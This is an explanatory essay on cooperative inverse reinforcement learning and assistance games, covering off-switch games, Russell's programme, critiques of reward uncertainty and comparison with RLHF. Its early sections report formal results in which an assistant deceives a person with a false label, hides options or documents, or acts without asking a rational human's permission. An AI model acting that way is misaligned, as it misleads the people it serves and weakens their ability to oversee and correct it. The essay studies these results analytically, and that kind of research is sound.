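An assistant that shares the human's goal often has a reason to reveal bad news. In one example, it installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Not running it is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human shouldn't run it. If the assistant turns on logging, the human runs it only when it will work, and the average is 0.5. Emmons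 and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the human observes, but they also find three situations in which an assistant may have a reason to.

In the first case, the assistant has information that it can't tell the person. The person wants to install one of several versions of a program, and only the assistant can see which versions are compatible with the rest of the system. Its best policy is to hide the incompatible versions. If two of six versions are compatible, hiding the other four raises the chance that a random pick will work from one in three to 100%.

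Removing information can help a rational person who knows the assistant's policy, because they can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which they couldn't learn from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. Hiding individual items also becomes unnecessary if the assistant can send the person unlimited messages. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this fully solves the problem in practice, since reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them.

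The second reason is more troubling, because the assistant shows the person something false. For example, a person might be choosing between two computers that both have ordinary processors, and care slightly about the brand. The assistant will later have to choose for them between an ordinary computer and one with graphics chips, a difference that matters to them much more than brand. If the assistant falsely labels one of the first two computers as having graphics chips, the person's choice will reveal whether they prefer a computer with them.

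Suppose the right brand is worth 1, the right type of computer is worth 10, and the wrong ones are worth nothing. With the trick, the person gets their preferred brand only half the time, which loses 0.5 on average. But the average value of the later choice rises from 5 to 10, so the deception leaves both the assistant and the person better off by 4.5. The incentive to deceive disappears if the two can communicate freely, or if the person is willing to use their choice as a code, picking the first machine to mean "graphics chips" even when they prefer the second. Few people would think of doing this, though.

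The third reason is that people make mistakes. A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual explains which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary explains only which is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with λ = 1 gets an average of

$$\tfrac12\cdot1\cdot\tfrac{e}{e+1}+\tfrac12\cdot7\cdot\tfrac{e^7}{e^7+1}\approx3.86$$

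from the manual. After reading the summary, they treat the better setting as worth 4, and get 4e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 3.93. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual, although neither player has any private information.

This result depends heavily on the Boltzmann model. The person does better with the summary because they are careless about small differences, and the summary leaves out how small the difference is. Someone who always picks the setting they know is better would do equally well with either document. People do get lost in long manuals, but an assistant that hides details because of a wrong model of their mistakes could easily do harm.

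### A rational human who knows less than the robot

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows the value U of the robot's proposed action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber et al., 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may then fail to defer even to a perfectly rational human.

A simple example shows why. A robot has a spare part that it could fit to a machine. The robot can see whether it is part A or part B, and the person knows whether the machine has socket 1 or socket 2. All four combinations are equally likely, and fitting the part is worth:

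| | Socket 1 | Socket 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | 3 | −1 |
| Part B | −4 | 2 |

The robot can fit the part at once, put it away for a value of 0, or ask permission. Asking doesn't reveal which part the robot has.

Suppose the robot always asks. A person with socket 1 expects −0.5 from saying yes, so they refuse. A person with socket 2 expects 0.5, so they agree. The pair average 0.25. Now suppose the robot fits part A without asking, and asks only about part B. Fitting part A is worth 1 on average. When the robot asks, the person can infer that it has part B, and agrees only if the machine has socket 2. This rule is also worth 1 on average. The pair now average 1, the most they can get without further communication.

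With part A, the robot therefore bypasses a rational person who knows something important, and half the time that person would have been right to stop it. Asking would be worse, because the person would assume that the robot had part B. In the original game, deferring was worth E[max(U, 0)]. Here, when the robot asks, the pair can get only

$$E\big[\max\big(0,\;E[U\mid\text{what the human knows, and that the robot asked}]\big)\big].$$

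The person can only choose based on an average over everything the robot might have seen, and that average can mix good actions with bad ones.

The problem goes away if the person can see everything the robot sees. The person then knows at least as much as the robot and can make any decision it could make, so a robot that asks never does worse than one that acts. The same is true if the robot can report what it knows before the person decides, and the person understands the report. In the example, this raises the average to 1.25. Private information is also harmless if it never changes the right decision. If part B had been worth 4 with socket 1 and −2 with socket 2, the person could have decided correctly without knowing which part it was.

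If the person instead tells the robot which socket the machine has, the pair again average 1.25, but the robot no longer has any reason to ask. A designer who distrusts the robot's model might still want the robot to ask every time. In this example, if the model is right and the robot can't report which part it has, asking every time lowers the average from 1 to 0.25.

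## Is CIRL a solution, a specification or a tool for analysis?

A designer can use the spare-part game to work out when a robot should ask permission, but nobody could build the robot from it. Experts on assistance games disagree about how much more the framework offers. Russell treats it as the basis for safe machines, and Hadfield-Menell mainly as a way to analyse designs. Some critics think the framework only moves the value alignment problem elsewhere without solving it.

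### Russell's programme

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, Russell argues that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and follow three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

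The three principles are close to a verbal version of Definition 1. The first corresponds to the shared reward, the second to θ being hidden from the robot, and the third to human actions being evidence about θ. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with a babysitting robot told to take the children to the park every Saturday. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go. A robot with a fixed goal would go anyway, but one trying to satisfy the mother's preferences would take the barricade as evidence that she wants the children at home.

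Russell calls machines built on these principles "provably beneficial". Any such proof would have to be conditional, like the off-switch theorem, in which an uncertain robot gains by deferring to the human if the human is rational and knows what the action is worth. A similar proof for a household robot would require a correct model of how the people in the house behave, which nobody has.

Russell is open about this in the book. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who summarised it for his Alignment Newsletter, lists several problems that it leaves open. People are nearly always in the middle of some nested plan, so most of their actions are only distantly connected to what they ultimately want. For example, Shah wasn't considering whether to become a fireman while he wrote the summary, so a machine shouldn't conclude that he had considered and rejected that career. People may also want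 different things during an experience than when they remember it later. Russell's programme therefore includes a large scientific project to work out how human preferences produce behaviour. The project aims for machines that are "provably beneficial", but the existing theorems cover only small games in which someone has already specified how preferences produce behaviour.

### A tool for studying how people specify goals

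Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said designing a current system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce existential risk on its own. Such a system would presumably combine Bayesian inference about people's objectives with some way of optimising its policy. He thought the inference methods of the time could not track the right kinds of uncertainty in a system capable enough to be dangerous.

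The Minecraft assistant has since handled 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but it did so by predicting each cell of a grid separately, after training on houses whose blueprints the researchers knew. Human values don't divide into cells like this, and nobody has a correct description of them to train on.

As a tool for analysis, an assistance game lets researchers study how a person communicates a goal to an AI system and what happens when they do it badly, because the model includes the person who sets the goal. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that AI research has always relied on someone outside the system to check whether it is doing what they want. When he worked on robot motion planning early in his PhD, he was that person, and he designed the tests and simulations. If an experiment went wrong and broke some hardware, he could try again, but outside the laboratory a system often has to behave correctly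 the first time.

This view also applies to methods that nobody designed as assistance games. Hadfield-Menell described supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, as a language for specifying goals. The makers of an image classifier, for example, use labelled photographs to specify what they want, and they can cheaply hire many people without special training to write the labels. You can judge any such language by how much it can express and how bad the result is when someone makes a mistake, as he did when he compared demonstrations with typed codes.

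He also said that "we are the humans in this assistance game", meaning that people today are trying to communicate goals to increasingly advanced systems. He didn't think this was a CIRL game, because it involves many people, changing rewards and a lot of partial information. CIRL is the simplest case, from which researchers can work towards the real one. For the long term, he thought CIRL's main use at the moment was to identify useful research, especially on estimating uncertainty about what people want.

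He was more hopeful about nearer-term benefits. A company like Facebook might be able to give its recommender system a qualitative goal, such as the kinds of content it wants to promote, instead of relying on clicks. Designers would also plan from the start for continuing oversight. He noted that people collect their training data, stop, and run a final test only in academic settings.

The easiest claim to defend is that assistance games are useful for analysis. In most of the later games, changing an assumption had a consequence that wasn't obvious beforehand. For example, private information can give a robot a reason to bypass a perfectly rational human. A designer can use that result without building a robot that solves the game.

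### A description of the goal

Shah calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want". He sees them as the mathematical counterpart of *coherent extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's proposal, written in English, that an AI should do roughly what humanity would want if we knew more and had thought about it longer. Both describe a good outcome, but neither explains how to build a machine that produces it, which requires knowing where the machine's capabilities will come from.

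Shah thinks quite highly of the framework, although the phrase sounds dismissive. He doesn't work on it mainly because it relies on explicit probability distributions over huge spaces of reward functions. Researchers don't have good techniques for those, and he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, to arrive before they develop them. If the only problem were that a small error in the model might be disastrous, he would still want a large part of the field to pursue assistance games while others looked for something with a wider margin of safety.

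If CIRL is a specification, though, it is an incomplete one. Once someone has chosen Θ, the prior and the other parts of Definition 1, we can in principle calculate how well a policy pair does, but the definition doesn't say how to choose them. The desk-clearing robot with no feature for handwriting may be playing its own game optimally while it throws away its owner's notes. Knowing that a robot is optimal in a CIRL game therefore tells us very little unless we also know that the game resembles the robot's actual situation.

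### Does an update rule only restate the problem?

Richard Ngo, who designed the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, argues that filling in the blanks is nearly the whole problem. In his original statement, he calls choosing an update rule that leads to a good goal "just a reframing" of the problem of choosing the goal. He calls the uncertainty "a red herring". He once included CIRL in his curriculum, partly out of deference to mainstream academia, but later decided to remove it.

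We can write out his argument using Bayes' rule. Let e be all the evidence that a robot will ever receive about θ. Its final belief, and the average reward function that it will then maximise, are

$$P(\theta\mid e)\propto P(e\mid\theta)\,P_0(\theta),\qquad \bar R=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid e)\,R(\cdot\,;\theta).$$

The evidence e comes from the world, but the designers choose the prior P₀ and the model of human behaviour P(e | θ). Together these determine the final reward function, so the designers have specified it indirectly. If they choose badly, the robot ends up with a bad goal, just as it would if they had typed one in. The robot is uncertain only until the evidence arrives. Ngo calls this indirect specification a *wrong-way reduction* because he thinks it doesn't turn a hard problem into an easier one, as a useful reduction would.

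But specifying something indirectly can be much easier. In the kitchen with two recipes, a designer who programs the robot to make soup will disappoint everyone who wants a sandwich. A one-line rule for inferring the recipe from the first ingredient works for both kinds of people. Russell made a similar point with his square-root algorithm. In Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky agreed that a rule able to learn all human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he added that this doesn't mean anyone knows such a rule or that it would fit into twenty lines of code.

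So "just a reframing" seems too strong as a general criticism of learning goals, but it has more force when we consider what a rule for learning human values would have to contain. Some defenders of reward uncertainty suggest starting with a *Solomonoff prior*, which covers every reward function a computer program could calculate and gives shorter programs more weight. Such a prior is very unlikely to exclude the true reward function, although no computer could handle it exactly. But it supplies only P₀. The robot also needs P(e | θ), the probability of observing e if program θ correctly describes what people want.

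Scott Alexander's example in the same post shows why this is difficult. He had spent the day writing and rewriting his article while frowning and occasionally cursing the keyboard. A sensible observer would say he doesn't value deleting paragraphs, but that judgement depends on knowledge about writers that a prior over programs doesn't include. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes the problem worse by showing that a preference for simple explanations can't separate people's values from their mistakes.

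Shah accepts that most of the work lies in the update rule, but doesn't think this makes the framework worthless. He compares CIRL to the rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change in speed to the fuel it burns. Someone who wanted to go to the Moon should be excited to discover that equation, he argues, even though 99 per cent of the problem would remain. Ngo replies that the rocket equation accounts for significantly more than 5 per cent of the conceptual work of getting to the Moon, whereas CIRL accounts for less than 5 per cent of that of alignment, and probably less than 1.

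Nobody has a way to measure these percentages, and Shah said he didn't know how Ngo was separating conceptual work from the rest. Shah's own estimate was that researchers who seriously tried to make assistance games work would have about a 50 per cent chance of concluding that this objection doomed the approach. He thought that if there were no other objections, those odds would make it obvious that the field should try. He and Ngo agree on where the difficulty is but disagree about whether locating it counts as progress.

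A different defence is that CIRL states a problem, so we should compare it with other statements of the problem instead of with proposed solutions. On this view, a precise mathematical object helps explain alignment to AI researchers who have little patience for talk of killer robots. The NIPS reviews are mixed evidence for this, since the reviewers asked good questions about the game but ignored the problem it was supposed to explain.

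### Why deep learning makes it harder

Ngo's argument applies to any kind of machine. Another objection concerns how developers build AI systems today, and it would remain even if developers had a perfect prior and a perfect model of human behaviour.

In an older style of AI, programmers decide where a system stores what it has learned about a person's goals. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, researchers wrote down a model of helicopter flight with a few free parameters, recorded a skilled pilot, and used inverse reinforcement learning to find the parameters' values. To make such a system uncertain, a designer could replace each value with a probability distribution.

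Deep learning offers no such place to put it. The objection goes as follows.

1. Developers choose a neural network and a *loss function*, a formula that scores its outputs.
2. Training adjusts the network's numbers, called *weights*, bit by bit to improve the score. In effect, it searches through possible programs for one that scores well.
3. The search itself is fairly simple, and the intelligent part is the program it finds. If we want a machine that is uncertain about human values and learns about them, that program has to do the learning.
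4. The score depends only on what the program does with the training inputs. Two programs that respond to those inputs in the same way get the same score, whatever happens inside them.
5. Some high-scoring programs may keep a belief about what people want, while others may rely on habits that happened to work in training. The score doesn't distinguish between them.

Suppose we train a robot in a kitchen where the person always goes first and the counter is always empty. People who want soup start with tomatoes, and people who want a sandwich start with bread. One program updates a belief about the recipe. Another follows the rule "after tomatoes make soup, after bread make a sandwich". The two programs behave identically throughout training.

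Now suppose both programs are in a kitchen where the tomatoes for the soup are already prepared. The person starts with bread, which both recipes need. The first program can work out that someone who wanted soup might now start with bread too, so it stays uncertain and prepares meat, which is useful either way. The second assumes the person wants a sandwich and prepares more bread, which the soup doesn't need. We could add kitchens like this one to the training, but there will always be situations we didn't include.

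Definition 1 doesn't specify what happens inside the robot either. It applies only to policies, so by that standard a collection of habits that leads to the best action after every possible history is as good as a belief. But training covers only a tiny share of the possible histories. The robot could use a belief to choose actions in the others, and the theorems don't show that training will produce one.

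Russell objected that this is a problem for systems based on deep learning, not for AI in general. Future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program, either because this works better or for safety. He noted that AlphaZero already uses an old-fashioned search through a tree of moves. Yudkowsky granted that we can train powerful systems that appear to pursue simple goals in sharply defined artificial environments, as long as the test isn't harder or more varied than the training.

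But he saw two gaps. We don't know whether such methods will keep a system pursuing its intended goal as it becomes generally intelligent, and we can't give it a goal that refers to things in the outside world. We can write a loss function that rewards a certain image on a webcam, but not one that refers to the actual paperclips in front of the camera. Human preferences are presumably at least as hard to refer to as paperclips.

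The Minecraft assistant is an example of the combination Russell had in mind, and it shows that a neural network can explicitly represent uncertainty about a goal. It worked because its predictions could be compared with the real blueprint during training. To train an assistant on human values in the same way, a developer would need to know what at least some people value.

### What language models keep from CIRL

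Many language-model assistants learn from human preferences through RLHF. The usual formula for how people choose between two answers is the Boltzmann-rational human with two options. If r is the reward for an answer, a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability

$$P(y_1\text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, typically with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. For a reward model that gives one score to each answer, the comparison with CIRL looks like this:

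| Part of CIRL | In RLHF |
|---|---|
| The robot serves a human reward that it has to learn | Kept, but a fitted score stands in for the reward |
| Human choices are evidence about the reward | Kept, in the form of comparisons |
| The reward belongs to one person | Replaced by a single score fitted to many people's choices |
| The robot has a belief over Θ | Dropped, because the reward model gives only its best estimate |
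| The robot acts partly in order to learn about θ | Dropped, unless the training rewards whole conversations in which asking pays off |
| The human chooses actions for their effect on the robot | Dropped, because the formula treats people as noisy judges |

Dropping the belief matters mainly when the assistant could still ask a question. When there is nothing left to learn, a CIRL robot also acts on a single average reward, by Theorem 2.

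Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for a summary of a document. Sixty per cent of people who ask this want notes for themselves, and the rest want something to send to a client. The right kind of summary is worth 1 and the wrong kind 0. Asking which kind they want and then writing it is worth 0.9, because the question takes a little time. Writing notes straight away is worth 0.6 on average, so an assistant that acted as the robot in CIRL would ask.

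Now suppose a developer shows people two replies, the notes and the question, and everyone reliably picks the one that is better for them. The 60 per cent who want notes choose the notes, because 1 is more than 0.9, and the others choose the question. The reward model is given the request but not what each person wants, so it learns that the notes usually win and scores them higher. Asking is worth 50 per cent more on average, but training favours guessing because the comparisons record how many people prefer each reply and not how strongly they prefer it.

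Oddly, less reliable judges would fix this. If people were Boltzmann-rational with λ = 1, those who wanted notes would be nearly indifferent, while the others would choose the question fairly consistently, so people overall would choose the question 57 per cent of the time. Developers could also collect ratings of how useful each conversation was as a whole. CIRL is useful here as a tool for analysis because developers can use it to identify what the comparisons left out without training an assistant by solving the game.

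No AI company appears to have announced that it trains a language-model assistant on an assistance-game objective. Some assistants do ask useful questions and adapt to a person during a conversation, as a CIRL robot would. According to the deep-learning objection, we can't tell from this behaviour alone whether the program keeps a belief about what the person wants or has only learned when people tend to respond well to a question.

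The people who use these assistants often resemble the human in CIRL more than the people who compare answers do. A user who rewrites a misunderstood prompt chooses words for their effect on what the machine will do next.
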